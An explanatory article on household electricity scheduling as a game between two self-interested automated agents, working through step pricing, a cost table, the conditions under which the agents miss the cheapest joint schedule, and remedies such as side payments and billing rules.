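# Household load scheduling as a repeated game between two consumers' automated agents

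## Why does one household's schedule affect another's bill?

Demand-side load management means changing when people use electricity, rather than how much power stations generate, to avoid costly peaks. British households could buy cheaper night-time power as early as 1978, according to *Beyond Tariffs* (2025), a study of the household market that a group of energy suppliers commissioned from the consultancy LCP Delta. Software can now pick the hour at which one household's dishwasher runs or car charges, without coordinating with the house next door. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) models two households that each hand their scheduling to such a program. In the model, both programs can settle on running the appliances at the same popular hour, day after day, although both households would pay less if they took turns.

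### Why the price climbs in steps

A wind or solar farm can produce an extra unit of electricity for almost nothing, while a gas-fired station burns fuel for every unit. In the market that Perera and colleagues describe, each generator offers a volume of power at a price. The grid operator switches generators on from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets demand, a process called merit-order dispatch. The most expensive generator running sets the price of every unit sold in that hour, so the price rises in steps as total demand grows. It stays flat while the current generator has spare capacity, then jumps when the next one has to start.

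Gas is often Britain's marginal source of electricity, the last one switched on. In the second half of 2024, UK households paid 44% more for electricity than the European median, and the *State of the Market Report* (2026) from Ofgem, the British energy regulator, attributes this mostly to gas being the marginal source.

The households' bills are linked because the price of electricity rises in steps with total demand. If P is total demand in a given hour, C(P) is the price at that demand, and q is one household's use, the household's energy cost for that hour is C(P) × q. The household controls q, but its neighbours' use is part of P, so their use can change the price it pays.

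Suppose power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour as long as a village draws no more than 100 kilowatts, and 20 cents for every kilowatt-hour once it draws more. The neighbours are drawing a total of 99 kilowatts when another household runs a 2-kilowatt dryer for an hour. The dryer's owner pays 40 cents, and the neighbours' combined bill for that hour rises from $9.90 to $19.80 even though they have changed nothing. Running the dryer in a quieter hour would have cost 20 cents, so the owner weighs a saving of 20 cents against the bother of waiting, without counting the neighbours' extra $9.90.

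The village is a made-up example. In a national market, one dryer almost never changes the price, but many dryers running at once do. Generation is also only part of what people pay for. Ofgem attributes 37% of a typical combined British gas and electricity bill for January to March 2026 to wholesale costs and 23% to the networks of wires and pipes.

### What a household can move

*Demand Side Management in Smart Grids using a Repeated Game Framework* (Song, Xiao and van der Schaar, 2013) divides a home's demand into non-shiftable and shiftable loads. Lighting, cooking and television are non-shiftable because people want them at particular times. Washing dishes or clothes is shiftable, as are heating and cooling within limits. Car charging is now the largest shiftable load. In Ofgem's *Flexibility and Net Zero (FANZ) Survey Findings report* (2026), based on a June 2025 survey of 4,385 British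 energy consumers, about 54% of households said they could move their laundry to off-peak times, and 63% of those with an electric car said they already charged it off-peak. The quarter of households with the most to move could shift about 243 kilowatt-hours a year, mainly car charging and laundry, while the next quarter could shift only 67.

Running appliances at other times can be inconvenient. Wet washing can sit in the drum until morning, or the car can be only half charged when somebody needs it. Among people in the survey who were unlikely to take up a tariff with cheaper and more expensive hours, 16% mentioned the noise of appliances running overnight. Researchers express this inconvenience in money and call it the discomfort cost. Perera and colleagues charge a household a fixed sum for every hour between an appliance's preferred and actual start times. Song and colleagues use a sum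 that grows with the difference between the day's consumption and the desired pattern, and add a fixed amount for any departure from the routine, which seems closer to how people feel.

A household that shifts its electricity use away from the peak bears the inconvenience alone, but everyone benefits. Song and colleagues show this with a price that has two levels, low until total demand passes a threshold and high above it. If the village peaks at 110 kilowatts, the threshold is 100 and each home can shift 2, then five homes have to shift. The peak price then falls for every home, but only those five are inconvenienced, so each household would rather leave the shifting to others.

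### When everybody moves to the cheap hour

If all the households shift their load to midnight because electricity is cheap then, midnight becomes the new peak. *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* (2026) documents this at a residential substation that serves many electric cars. The network tariff there was cheapest between midnight and six in the morning, and 76% of the times demand exceeded the substation's capacity fell in those six hours. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026) reports a similar peak on a rural line with electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels. The voltage problems at the far end of that line disappeared when the cars started charging at different times.

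When the electricity price responds to demand, each extra car that charges in a cheap hour raises that hour's price a little, until some owners save more by charging at another time. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) argues that simulations overstate the local peaks that home batteries cause under real-time pricing because they ignore this effect. The effect doesn't always prevent peaks, though. According to *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks in the local grid* (2026), some hours, typically sunny middays, are so cheap that the price would stay attractive even if every battery in the country charged at full power, so they all do. Any part of a tariff that suppliers or network companies fix in advance doesn't respond to demand, so it doesn't discourage households from charging at the same time.

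One household's schedule affects another's bill when the price of electricity responds to their combined demand. If two neighbours both charge batteries at one in the morning, each raises the price the other pays. Under a fixed night rate, they would still strain the transformer, but neither would change the other's bill for that night.

Few homes face responsive prices yet. In the European Union, about 52% of household customers had a single fixed-price, fixed-term electricity contract and only 7% had a dynamic one, which follows the market, according to *High energy bills and fixed contracts continue to prevail in EU retail energy markets* (2026) from ACER, the EU agency of energy regulators. In Great Britain, 835,000 customers, or 2.8% of the market, had a smart time-of-use tariff in July 2025, 68% more than a year earlier. Most of these tariffs were for car owners, and such tariffs usually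 set their cheap and expensive hours months ahead. The American figure is much larger, at 18.2 million customers in "dynamic pricing" programmes in 2023, but it includes ordinary time-of-use rates, according to the *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025) by the staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator.

Most people don't yet pay a price as responsive as the one in the game. The closest practical equivalent is probably the local tariff that *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* recommends, which rises as the neighbourhood transformer nears capacity. On a street with such a tariff, a handful of electric cars charging could change the price.

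### Software that does the shifting

Automatic scheduling has advanced further than responsive pricing. LCP Delta distinguishes three levels. With manual control, a person starts the device each time. With scheduled control, the person sets a timer once. With autonomous control, the household sets limits, such as a full battery by seven, and a third party decides the rest as prices and grid conditions change. LCP Delta counted more than 300,000 British households that let their energy supplier manage their car charging autonomously in 2025. In Ofgem's survey, 40% of electric-car users said their main way of charging is to start as soon as they plug in, 32% use a timer, and 23% use a charger that picks the cheapest or greenest hours itself. Only 2% said an outside company is in charge. This seems inconsistent with LCP Delta's count, unless many drivers whose supplier runs the charger chose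 the "smart charger" answer. Discomfort with outside control may be the main limit on adoption, since 53% of all respondents disliked the idea of a company managing their car charging.

A supplier that controls thousands of cars can stagger their charging. The delegated agent in the work of Perera and colleagues is instead software that chooses appliance start times for only one household. For each appliance, the household gives the agent an earliest, preferred and latest start, and a monetary cost for each hour away from the preferred start. The agent picks a start within that window, aiming to keep the household's combined energy and discomfort cost low.

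The agent receives the day's price table and can observe prices and total demand afterwards, but it does not know which appliances the neighbours own, when they like to run them or how much they mind waiting. A central scheduler could collect this information and compute the best plan, but Perera and colleagues object that every household would have to take part and report honestly, and that a household could gain by exaggerating its inconvenience. Sharing this information would also reduce privacy, since a record of when a family washes, cooks and drives reveals a lot about them.

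The agent therefore has to learn from results. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number measuring how well each turned out, and gradually favours those that turned out better. Here one day is one trial, and the number is the day's cost. But the household next door also has an agent learning at the same time, so a start time that was cheap last week may be expensive this week only because the other agent has found it too.

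### Choices that depend on somebody else's choice

Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. *Game Theoretic Methods for the Smart Grid* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2012) defines a game in its simplest form as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives each player a number for every combination of actions. Here the number is a cost, so lower is better.

Two flatmates, Ana and Ben, share a tank that holds enough hot water for one proper shower at a time. Both like to shower at seven, but if both do, they get lukewarm water, which each would pay £4 to avoid. Either could get up at six instead, which each would pay £5 to avoid. If both get up at six, they lose sleep and still get lukewarm water. Each cell of the cost table lists Ana's cost first and Ben's second.

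| | Ben at seven | Ben at six |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana at seven** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana at six** | 5, 0 | 9, 9 |

A best response is the action with the lowest cost to a player, given what the other player does. If Ben showers at seven, Ana's cost is 4 if she also showers at seven and 5 if she gets up early to shower at six, so seven is her best response. If Ben showers at six, her cost is 0 at seven and 9 at six, so seven is still her best response. Showering at seven is therefore Ana's dominant strategy, meaning it is her best response whatever Ben does. The table is symmetric, so it is Ben's dominant strategy too.

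A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions where neither player can lower their own cost by changing only their own action. Here the only equilibrium is for Ana and Ben both to shower at seven. This is a weaker condition than dominance, because each action need only be best against the other player's actual choice. Some games have no dominant strategy but several equilibria, and in those games knowing the equilibria isn't enough to predict which one the players will reach.

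At the equilibrium, the flatmates bear a joint cost of 8. If one of them gets up at six, the joint cost falls to 5, the lowest in the table, but neither volunteers because the volunteer's cost would rise from 4 to 5 while the other's fell from 4 to zero. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Ana and Ben agree that showering at the same time is wasteful, but they disagree about who should give way. They could alternate if the game were repeated over several mornings, but a one-shot game covers only one.

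Saad and colleagues call a game like this noncooperative, meaning that the players have no way to communicate or to bind each other. Despite the name, the players may still cooperate, but only if cooperation benefits each player without outside enforcement. Two scheduling agents on the same street are in that position because they have no contract and neither owes the other household anything.

The households have the same problem as the flatmates, with an appliance's preferred start time in place of "seven" and a higher price in place of lukewarm water. Can agents that each serve one household reach a schedule that is good for both if they have access to prices and total demand but not to each other's preferences?

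## How is appliance scheduling reduced to a two-player game?

A household has several appliances and can start each at many different hours. Perera and colleagues model this problem in full, then reduce it to a game in which two agents each have only two actions. The costs in the smaller game depend on how much power an appliance draws, how steeply the price rises and how much the owner minds waiting, all of which come from the full model.

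### The full model

The model divides a day into equal steps, here one hour each. Each appliance runs without interruption for a duration d at a constant power w. Its owner sets the start window and the preferred start, and the discomfort rate η is the penalty for each hour between the actual and preferred starts. For example, a car that needs 5 kilowatts for four hours, and whose owner prefers to start charging at 6 p.m., has w = 5, d = 4 and a preferred start of 18. If the day ends at midnight, the car must start by 20 to finish in time.

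Once every appliance has a start time, the costs follow by addition. The price C(P) again depends on total demand P, and a household's cost for the day is

energy cost + discomfort cost = Σ C(P) × (own load) + Σ η × |actual start − preferred start|,

where the first sum runs over the hours of the day and the second over the household's appliances.

Perera and colleagues adapted the model from work by other researchers at Monash University in Australia. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Fast Electrical Demand Optimization Under Real-Time Pricing* (He, Wallace and colleagues, 2017), simulated 1,000 to 21,000 households with ten tasks each. Each household scheduled its tasks against a set of prices, and a coordinator then added up the demand, calculated new prices and sent them back. This repeated until no household could lower its cost by rescheduling. On average, peak demand fell by 18%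 and the electricity cost by 12%.

Perera and colleagues remove the coordinator. They draw preferred start times from Australian household data and price steps from 396 days of bids in the Australian electricity market, with about a third of the days kept for testing. On the test days, they compare the cheapest joint schedule, found by an optimisation program that has data on every appliance in every home, with the schedule produced by separately trained agents that each try to lower their own household's cost. With six households, the highest cost under the separate agents was more than double the highest cost under the optimiser.

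That gap could arise because the households' interests pull them towards the same hours or because the agents learned badly. Perera and colleagues concede that noisy training and the need to tune parameters make it hard to trace effects in the full problem, so they turn to a case small enough to solve by hand.

### Two households with one appliance each

Two identical households each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting at two in the morning. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour while their total demand is at most 5 kilowatts, and $10 when it is higher. Each hour of delay costs the owner $30 in discomfort. These electricity prices are unrealistically high, but only the ratios matter, so the dollars could be cents.

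The load is realistic for an electric car. *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices* (Perotti, Lundblad and colleagues, 2026), a study of Swedish grids, uses driving logs in which 139 cars charged at home at an average of 4.7 kilowatts. Ten hours is a long run, delivering about as much energy as one of those cars took at home in eight days, but its length does not affect the result of the calculation below.

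If both appliances start at two, total demand is 10 kilowatts for ten hours, and each household pays $500 for 50 kilowatt-hours at $10 each. If one household starts an hour later, the two runs overlap for nine hours. That household pays $450 for the overlap and $25 for the hour it runs alone. Its $30 of discomfort brings its total cost to $505, which is $5 more than before. The other household also runs alone for one hour and pays $475, saving $25.

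Every further hour has the same effect until the runs no longer overlap:

| Hours moved | Mover pays | Neighbour pays | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $505 | $475 | $980 |
| 5 | $525 | $375 | $900 |
| 10 | $550 | $250 | $800 |

Beyond ten hours the mover only adds discomfort. The cheapest joint schedule therefore has one household starting at two and the other at noon.

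Perera and colleagues set the price at $5 for the first 5 kilowatts and $10 "thereafter". Their totals fit only if the $10 price applies to all the power once demand passes the threshold, as in a market where the most expensive generator sets the price of every unit. "Thereafter" could also mean that only the extra kilowatt-hours cost $10, but then the two households would pay $375 each at the shared peak, or $750 together. Separating their loads would cost $800, so they would do better to keep their appliances on the same schedule.

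### From dollars to the cost table

The reduction keeps two of the possible start times, noon ("Away") and two o'clock ("Preferred"). If both households choose Away, their loads still coincide, so each pays $500 for energy and incurs $300 in discomfort.

Every household pays at least $250, the price of its electricity in uncongested hours. Subtracting this amount from every entry leaves a congestion cost of $250 at the shared peak, and dividing the results by $250 makes that cost equal to 1. Neither step changes the order of a player's outcomes, so each agent's best choice stays the same.

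| A household's situation | Cost in dollars | Minus 250, divided by 250 | General form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, neighbour Away | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Preferred, neighbour Preferred | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Away, neighbour Preferred | 550 | 1.2 | 1 + p |
| Away, neighbour Away | 800 | 2.2 | 2 + p |

Perera and colleagues arrange the general form as a game. Each cell gives the first household's cost and then the second's.

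| | Second: Preferred | Second: Away |
|---|---|---|
| **First: Preferred** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 + p |
| **First: Away** | 1 + p, 0 | 2 + p, 2 + p |

p is how much more a household loses by moving alone than by sharing the peak, divided by the congestion cost. In the example it is 0.2, because moving costs $50 more than staying and the congestion cost is $250. Perera and colleagues sometimes call p the inconvenience cost, which can mislead, because the whole discomfort of moving is 1 + p, and p is the part left after subtracting the congestion cost that the mover avoids. The flatmates with the small hot-water tank played the same form of game, with p = 0.25, since getting up early was a quarter worse for each of them than lukewarm water.

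Perera and colleagues treat p as a free number and do not connect it to the appliances. The connection is easy to calculate from their model, and the formula that follows is such a calculation, which does not appear in their paper. Write Δ for the price step, $5 in the example. An hour of overlap raises a household's bill by wΔ, so sharing the peak for the whole run costs it wΔd. To avoid the overlap, a household has to move by the full length of the run, at a discomfort cost of ηd. In the table the first amount is 1 and the second is 1 + p. Dividing the second by the first, the duration cancels:

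p = η / (wΔ) − 1.

With η = 30, w = 5 and Δ = 5, this gives 30/25 − 1 = 0.2. The formula compares the cost of waiting an hour with the cost of sharing the peak for an hour, and p is zero when the two are equal.

Large appliances have a lower p than small ones if their owners mind waiting equally. Suppose two appliances of the same kind are enough to trigger the higher price on a line, with the discomfort rate still at $30 and the price step at $5. For two 7.5-kilowatt chargers, p is −0.2. Waiting costs a household less than sharing the peak, so its agent would move the charger for that household's own benefit. For two 2.5-kilowatt dryers, p is 1.4, and the owner would much rather pay the higher price than wait.

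The duration cancels only when the mover has to wait exactly as long as the neighbour's appliance runs. If other loads keep the line busy for longer and the mover has to wait k hours, the formula becomes p = ηk / (wΔd) − 1. A two-hour run that has to move four hours has a discomfort cost of $120 and saves $50, so p rises from 0.2 to 1.4. Moving a short task out of the middle of a long evening peak therefore has a high discomfort cost relative to the saving, even when the owner doesn't especially mind each hour of waiting.

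### What the table leaves out

The table includes only two start times, 2 a.m. and noon. Leaving out the times in between does not change what the agents choose on a single day. Each hour of shifting saves a household at most $25 and costs it $30, whatever the neighbour does, so 2 a.m. is the cheapest of all the start times.

But leaving out the other start times also removes some compromises. If both households preferred to start at two in the morning, one could start at midnight and the other at ten. Their runs would not overlap, and they would pay $310 and $490, so both would be better off on the same day than at the shared peak. If both preferred seven in the morning, one could start at two and the other at noon, and each would pay $400. Neither arrangement would hold if the game were played for only one day, because a household saves $5 for every hour it moves back towards its preferred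 time. In the two-action game one household has to bear the whole shift, so both can gain only by alternating from day to day or by paying each other.

The table also assumes that two households that both move will choose the same new hour. If one went to noon and the other to midnight, neither would meet congestion, and each would lose less than 2 + p. The assumption doesn't affect the best choice on one day, since a household that plays Preferred loses nothing when its neighbour moves, but it does affect how much the households lose when they mix up whose turn it is.

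Adding a second appliance can change the game more seriously. Suppose each household's load in the example is split into two appliances of 2.5 kilowatts, each with a discomfort rate of $15. Both households leave one appliance at two and move the other to noon. Demand never exceeds 5 kilowatts, so each household's cost is $250 for energy and $150 for discomfort, or $400 in all. If one household moves its second appliance back to two, demand at that hour rises to 7.5 kilowatts, the price doubles for both of its appliances, and its cost rises to $500. Neither household gains by going back, so this efficient schedule is a Nash equilibrium of a single day. Running everything at two is also still an equilibrium, because if only one household moved an appliance to noon, its cost would be $525.

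Perera and colleagues report the same pattern for two households with two appliances each. Their game has two Nash equilibria, one of which is the cheapest schedule overall. The dilemma in the small table therefore depends partly on each household having a single load that it can't divide. Larger cases are hard to check because the number of schedules grows exponentially with the number of appliances. If every appliance can start at any of 24 hours, a household with two appliances has 576 schedules, and two such households have 331,776 combinations.

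Real households also differ. If the second owner's discomfort rate were $45 instead of $30, the first household would have a p of 0.2 and the second a p of 0.8. The cheapest plan would then be for the first household to move every day, at a joint cost of $800. Taking turns would no longer be the best schedule, but its average cost of $875 would still beat the $1,000 cost at the shared peak. The first household would be unlikely to agree to move every day without compensation. When the appliances differ in size, the households' congestion costs differ too, so the two numbers in a cell are in different units and can't simply be added.

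The table also leaves out day-to-day changes in conditions. The price steps vary in the market bids that Perera and colleagues use for their full experiments. If the step in the example were $10 on one day and $2 on the next, p would be −0.4 and then 2, so an agent would move readily on the first day and very reluctantly on the second. Alternating by the calendar could then give one household most of the days when waiting is worthwhile and the other most of the days when it isn't.

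The last assumption is that a single household can change the price. Consider a street of ten such homes where the price doubles above 25 kilowatts. If five homes move their load, the other five pay the low price. If only one does, the remaining nine still draw 45 kilowatts and save nothing. The home that moved has paid $50 extra without helping any neighbour, so none has a favour to return. A single household is normally in this position in a national market. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) studies games in which each player's cost depends on its own choice and on the average choice. As the population grows, the Nash equilibrium approaches the outcome in which every player assumes it cannot affect the average.

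*On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games* (Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros, 2018) studies the ratio of the cost at equilibrium to the lowest possible cost. In the example with two households, this ratio is 1,000/800, or 1.25. For some smooth price rules, such as a price proportional to a power of the hour's demand, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of cars grows, so a larger population doesn't always make the equilibrium less efficient. These rules don't include prices that jump at a threshold.

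### When two players are a fair picture

The closest real case to the two-player game is two homes at the end of a weak line. Where a transformer serves only a few customers, one household's peak largely sets the peak of the whole network. Perotti and colleagues simulated the low-voltage grids that serve 5.1 million Swedish customers. They found that a fee on each household's own monthly peak brought the transformer's peak below that of today's charging habits in 80% of networks with one to five customers, but in only about 1% of those with six to fifty. However, 87% of customers share their network with more than twenty others.

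Even two homes on one small transformer are in this game only if their tariff makes each home's bill depend on the other's schedule. The Swedish wholesale price doesn't reflect conditions on the local grid, and a charge on a household's own peak doesn't depend on what the neighbour does. For large networks, Perotti and colleagues argue for a tariff on the combined peak of a group of households, or for prices that follow the load on the local grid. Either would make one neighbour's schedule affect the other's bill, as in the table.

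The other natural case is a market with two large operators, each scheduling the appliances of many homes. In the street of ten, two operators with five homes each would restore the table exactly, because moving five homes together brings the price down. If all the homes are alike, p is also the same as for two single homes, since an operator's load and its customers' total discomfort grow in proportion. The case study in Motalleb and Ghorbani (2016), *A Game-Theoretic Model of Demand Response Aggregator Competition for Selling Stored Energy*, has two companies of this kind, each controlling the batteries of many houses, but they compete to sell stored energy and choose bids instead of hours.

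Unlike a household with one appliance, an operator can move half of its load, so the same arithmetic applies to it as to a household with two appliances. If both operators leave half of their homes at the preferred hour and move the rest, neither gains by bringing the moved homes back, because that would raise the price for its other customers. Limiting an operator to two actions is accurate only if it has to give all its customers the same schedule.

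Some researchers use a two-player game to approximate a game among many independent players. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for analysing games through simulation, calls this player reduction. In one version, each player in the small game represents an equal block of players in the large one, as if the block acted together. The method needs players that are alike, and according to the survey, the approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case. A more careful version has each player in the small game control one player in the large game and treats everyone else as blocks. It preserves the equilibria in which everyone makes the same choice, and it was fairly accurate for simulated financial markets with up to 216 traders.

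A table that treats the ten homes on the street as two blocks of five gives the right answer for a single day, which is that everyone starts at two. It is unreliable for turn-taking, because without an operator nobody can make five homes move on the same day.

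## When do two self-interested agents end up with a worse schedule than they could have?

In the one-shot game, each agent chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. If the neighbour has chosen Away, staying at Preferred costs a household nothing and moving costs it 2 + p, so it should stay. If the neighbour has chosen Preferred, staying costs 1 and moving costs 1 + p, so it should stay if p is positive and move if p is negative.

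| p | What happens on a single day | Joint cost | Cheapest joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | One household moves | 1 + p | 1 + p |
| Between 0 and 1 | Both stay at Preferred | 2 | 1 + p |
| Above 1 | Both stay at Preferred | 2 | 2 |

When p is below 0, as for the pair of 7.5-kilowatt chargers, a household benefits from moving if the other stays. The two still have to settle who moves, because there are two equilibria in which only one household moves, and each household prefers the one in which the other moves. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. In that equilibrium, at p = −0.2, each household stays on 90% of days, both charge at the popular hour on 81% of days, and the joint cost averages 1.8, compared with 0.8 when only one household moves.

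When p is between 0 and 1, Preferred is the dominant strategy, so neither household moves and their joint cost is 2. If one moved, the joint cost would be 1 + p. Perera and colleagues therefore give 0 < p < 1 as the condition for a dilemma. The households together lose 1 − p times the congestion cost, which is 0.8 × $250 = $200 in the worked example. The loss is largest when p is just above zero, where each household is almost willing to move unprompted.

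When p is above 1, the two agents' joint cost is lowest if they share the peak. With p = 1.4, moving one of the 2.5-kilowatt dryers would raise that cost from 2 to 2.4. Both agents run the dryers at the popular hour, so their owners don't end up with a worse schedule than they could have.

### The condition in dollars per hour

The condition is easier to check against real appliances when it is written in physical units. Since p = η/(wΔ) − 1, p lies between 0 and 1 when

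wΔ < η < 2wΔ,

where η is the discomfort of an hour's delay, w the appliance's power and Δ the price step. Every hour of overlap that the mover avoids takes wΔ off its own bill and the same amount off the neighbour's. The mover's agent compares the discomfort with wΔ, since it counts only one of the two savings. Somebody who paid both bills would compare it with 2wΔ. The agents go wrong when the discomfort is more than one household's saving but less than the two savings together.

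With a price step of $5, the limits for the 5-kilowatt appliances are $25 and $50 an hour, and the owners' $30 lies between them. The limits for the chargers are $37.50 and $75, so $30 is low enough for one household to move unprompted. The limits for the dryers are $12.50 and $25, so $30 is too high for moving to be worthwhile.

With 5-kilowatt appliances and a discomfort rate of $30, the dilemma exists only when the price step is between $3 and $6. Since the step changes from day to day, the same two neighbours could face all three cases in one week. The upper limit on the discomfort rate also depends on the neighbour's appliance. If it draws more power than the mover's, the neighbour saves more for each hour of overlap avoided, and a wider range of discomfort rates produces a dilemma.

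### Why it isn't a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of why self-interested players fail to cooperate, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The household game also has a dominant strategy, staying, which corresponds to defecting. But if both households "cooperate" by moving, they collide at the new hour and also suffer the discomfort of moving.

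| Outcome for one player | Rank in the prisoner's dilemma | Rank in the household game |
|---|---|---|
| Defects (stays) while the other cooperates (moves) | Best | Best |
| Both cooperate (both move) | Second | Worst |
| Both defect (both stay) | Third | Second |
| Cooperates (moves) while the other defects (stays) | Worst | Third |

Neill's *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma* describes a closer relative, a game that keeps the payoff ranking of the prisoner's dilemma but makes alternating more profitable than mutual cooperation. In one example, two companies decide when to release a new version of a product. A company that releases alone earns 7 and its rival 0. Each earns 3 if neither releases and 1 if both do. By taking turns they average 3.5, more than they would earn by both holding back. The households also gain most by taking turns, but they get the worst outcome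 of all if both move, whereas the companies still do fairly well if both hold back.

Another of Neill's examples matches the household game if the penalty for clashing presents is made large enough. Two people each decide whether to give the other a present. The giver loses 4 points and the recipient gains 8. If the presents clash, as when both are tickets for the same evening, each person loses another 3 points, and taking turns becomes better than giving at the same time. If that penalty is above 8 points, each person does worse when both give than when they give and get nothing back. Neill cites O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Two households that both move their loads to noon make the same sort of sacrifice.

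Two agents that both want to minimise their joint cost can therefore still miss most of the possible saving if they cannot agree on who moves. In the worked example, if each moves at random with the same probability, the best they can do is for each to move on one day in five, on average. They then share the peak on 64% of days, keep apart on 32% and both move on 4%, at an average joint cost of $960. This saves $40 of a possible $200. As Neill points out, players who want to take turns still have to avoid rounds in which both take the turn or neither does.

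### Paying the neighbour to move

No single day's schedule is better for both households than sharing the peak, because the one that moves pays 1 + p instead of 1. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, then, an enforceable promise to cooperate isn't enough on its own to make both better off that same day. They could toss a coin to decide who moves, and each would expect to pay 0.6 in the worked example, but the loser would do better to ignore the result and stay.

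A payment from the household that stays to the one that moves can fix this. If the payment is s, the mover's cost becomes 1 + p − s, which is less than 1 if s is more than p. The household that stays pays s in place of the congestion cost of 1, so it gains if s is less than 1. Any payment between p and 1 leaves both better off. In the worked example, that range is $50 to $250, and a payment of $150 would leave each household with a total cost of $400.

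The payment turns the dilemma into a game like the one with p below 0. Each agent now prefers to move if the other stays and to stay if the other moves, so they still have to settle who moves. A payment of (1 + p)/2 makes the two roles equally good, so the agents at least have no reason to compete for one of them.

Such a payment would be hard for two anonymous agents to arrange. On a single day, the household that stayed has no reason to pay once the neighbour has moved, so the two need a contract or a third party to hold the money. Saad and colleagues accordingly treat side payments as part of cooperative game theory, in which players can communicate and agree on terms. The household that pays also needs to know that the neighbour gave something up. A meter can show that the neighbour's dishwasher ran at noon, but not whether the neighbour would have preferred noon anyway.

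Even with a binding contract, only the mover knows its true discomfort rate, so it can exaggerate. An owner with a rate of $30 could claim $45, which would raise p from 0.2 to 0.8 and the lowest acceptable payment from $50 to $200. If the owner claimed $55, p would appear to be above 1 and the neighbour would see no reason to pay. As p nears 1, the gap between the lowest and highest acceptable payments shrinks, so the cost of arranging the deal could easily exceed the gain.

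A supplier could put the compensation into the bills instead. *Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues, 2017) describes a bill equal to the difference between the system's cost with a household and its lowest possible cost without that household. Each household then pays for the cost it adds to the system, which removes the reason to crowd the peak. However, the bills don't add up to the cost of the electricity, so the supplier has to rescale them, and it needs every household's constraints to calculate them. Jacquot and colleagues call the scheme hardly tractable and use it only as a benchmark.

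### The claim that self-interest is enough

Much of the engineering research on household scheduling starts from a more hopeful result. Mohsenian-Rad, Wong and colleagues (2010) proved in *Autonomous Demand Side Management Based on Game-Theoretic Energy Consumption Scheduling* that households can reach the lowest possible total cost even when each household's scheduler minimises only that household's bill. Their proof assumes that the cost of supplying electricity in each hour is strictly convex, so each extra kilowatt-hour costs more than the one before. It also assumes that a scheduler can spread an appliance's energy over its permitted hours in any proportion.

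The outcome depends largely on the billing rule. Each household pays a share of the day's total cost equal to its share of the day's total consumption, whichever hours it used, so by rescheduling it can lower its bill only by lowering the total cost. All the schedulers are therefore minimising the same cost. In a simulation with ten households, they took turns adjusting their schedules, and the daily cost fell from $44.77 to $37.90 within 22 adjustments. Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues also proved that no household gains by announcing a false schedule, and they contrasted this with the prisoner's dilemma.

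Households in this model don't mind when an appliance runs within its permitted hours. Saad and colleagues noted in their survey that the results would change significantly if timing mattered to the users. For example, suppose the cost of each hour is the square of the demand, which is strictly convex, and two households have one unit of load each. If both use the popular hour, the total cost is 2² = 4, and each pays 2. If they use different hours, the total is 1 + 1 = 2, and each pays 1. Subtracting the 1 that each pays in any case and adding a discomfort of 1 + p for moving away from the popular hour gives exactly the table that Perera and colleagues use. The dilemma therefore remains under a convex cost and a shared bill when the owners care about timing.

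Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues (2017), in *Demand Response in the Smart Grid*, added a discomfort cost to the 2010 game and found that the schedulers then minimise the total electricity cost plus each household's discomfort weighted by the ratio of everyone's consumption to that household's own. For two equal households the ratio is two, so the agents together behave as if discomfort counted double. In the small example, moving one household cuts the electricity cost by 2 and adds a discomfort of 1 + p, so the move is worthwhile if p is below 1. The agents, however, make the move only if p is below 0, so the dilemma arises when p is between 0 and 1.

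How much the households lose depends on whether they can split their loads. Suppose in the same example that each household can move any part of its unit, with discomfort proportional to the amount moved, and p is 0.2. Under hour-by-hour billing, the households split each hour's cost according to their use in that hour.

| Schedule | Load moved, out of 2 units | Electricity plus discomfort |
|---|---|---|
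| Agents' choice, loads can't be split | 0 | 4.00 |
| Agents' choice, loads can be split, daily-share bills | 0.4 | 3.20 |
| Agents' choice, loads can be split, hour-by-hour bills | 0.6 | 3.04 |
| Cheapest possible | 0.7 | 3.02 |

If the agents can split their loads, they still shift too little load, but the waste falls from about a third of the lowest cost to 6% with daily-share bills and to less than 1% with hour-by-hour bills. Jacquot and colleagues found similar results when they simulated 30 Texan households using consumption data from January 2016. The equilibrium was within about 0.1% of the best schedule with hour-by-hour bills, while the loss could exceed 10% with daily-share bills.

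The model makes one assumption that favors the agents. It measures discomfort as the square of the departure from a household's preferred pattern, so a small shift causes almost no discomfort and every household shifts a little. That may suit a car that can charge more slowly over more hours, but a dishwasher that runs either at seven or at midnight is closer to the case where loads can't be split.

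Unlike daily-share billing, hour-by-hour billing also rewards flexible households. Baharlouei, Hashemi and colleagues give an example with three users in *Achieving Optimality and Fairness in Autonomous Demand Response*. Two of the users need 10 kilowatt-hours each. One must use it in the first hour, and the other can use it in the first or the second. Under daily-share billing both pay $17.49. Under hour-by-hour billing the inflexible user pays $21.25 and the flexible one $20.87. This small reward of 38 cents wouldn't resolve the dilemma between the two households with one appliance each. They already pay hour by hour, and when one moves its appliance to another hour, the other's electricity bill falls by just as much.

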